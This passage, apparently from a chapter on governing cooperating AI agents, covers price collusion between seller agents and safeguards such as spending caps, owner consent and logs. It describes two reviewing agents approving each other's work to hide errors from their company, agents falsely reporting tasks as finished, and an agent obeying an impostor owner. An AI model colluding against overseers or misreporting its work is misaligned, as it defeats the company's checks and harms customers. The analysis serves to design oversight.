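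When sellers cooperate on price, they can harm customers. Tewolde and colleagues counted it a success when the two sellers in the traveller's dilemma kept their prices near $5 instead of undercutting each other down to $2. But if a real customer pays $5 instead of $2, the sellers' extra $3 comes from the customer. If another customer was willing to pay only $4 and so buys nothing, the sellers and customers together are worse off.

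Cooperation becomes collusion when agents gain by weakening competition or checks that other people rely on. The same things that help agents cooperate, such as repeated meetings, public records, contracts and readable code, can also help them collude. They may not need an explicit agreement. If two sellers' agents each respond to the other's price cuts by cutting their own prices, neither gains much by cutting first. Prices can then stay high for the same reason that tit for tat keeps agents giving, even if neither owner asked for this.

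Agents can also collude against the people who oversee them. Suppose a company has two agents review each other's work. Each makes a mistake in 10% of its tasks, and an honest reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, so 2% of tasks go out with an error. If each agent approves all of the other's work in return for the same treatment, the figure rises to 10%. Both agents appear to be doing well, and the company may not find out about the errors until a customer complains.

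The company could make it harder for agents to return favours by changing the pairs often and hiding who reviewed what. But the agents would also find it harder to build up useful cooperation, such as sharing spare computing time. It therefore makes sense to restrict contact mainly between agents that are supposed to compete or check one another.

### What caps, consent and logs prevent

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* lists safeguards including human approval, activity that people can follow, automatic monitoring and ways to attribute an agent's actions. An owner can also cap how much an agent spends on gifts to strangers.

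A cap limits the damage from abuse, but one that is too low excludes strangers with the largest genuine needs. Suppose 100 strangers ask a company's robots for charge. Eighty need 2 units each, ten need 5 each, and ten are cheats that will each take as much as the cap allows, up to 50. A partial charge is useless to an honest stranger, so the robots give nothing to honest strangers that need more than the cap.

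| Cap per stranger | Honest strangers helped | Units given to honest strangers | Units lost to cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 210 | 500 |
| 5 units | 90 | 210 | 50 |
| 2 units | 80 | 160 | 20 |
| No help allowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cap of 5 units prevents 90% of the abuse without blocking any genuine help. Lowering it to 2 saves another 30 units from cheats but leaves ten honest robots without the charge they need. As with screening, the company doesn't bear the honest robots' losses, so it may well choose the lower cap. It also needs a limit on total spending, because cheats may come back under new names.

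Asking the owner each time prevents more help than a cap does. A robot with ten minutes of charge left can't wait an hour for another robot's owner to reply. OpenAI also warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything. Owners can avoid both problems by giving permission in advance. For example, an owner could let a robot give up to 5 units to any one stranger and up to 50 a day to all strangers combined, as long as it keeps enough for its own next job.

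Consent is useful only if the agent can tell who is giving it. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a stranger adopted the name of an agent's owner. The agent noticed this in an existing conversation, but in a new private conversation it accepted the same impostor as its owner and followed instructions to delete its own files.

Logging rarely stops an agent from helping, because the agent can act first and the owner can check later. Logs can also reveal patterns that no single request would show, such as one stranger slowly filling up the storage. But the system itself has to keep the records, since agents in the study sometimes reported completing tasks that they hadn't finished. Logs also can't undo a gift. An owner can recharge a battery the next day, so a cap and a log are probably enough for small gifts of charge. Nobody can take back a disclosed email, so an agent should ask the owner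 before sharing private information, even if some strangers have to wait for an answer.
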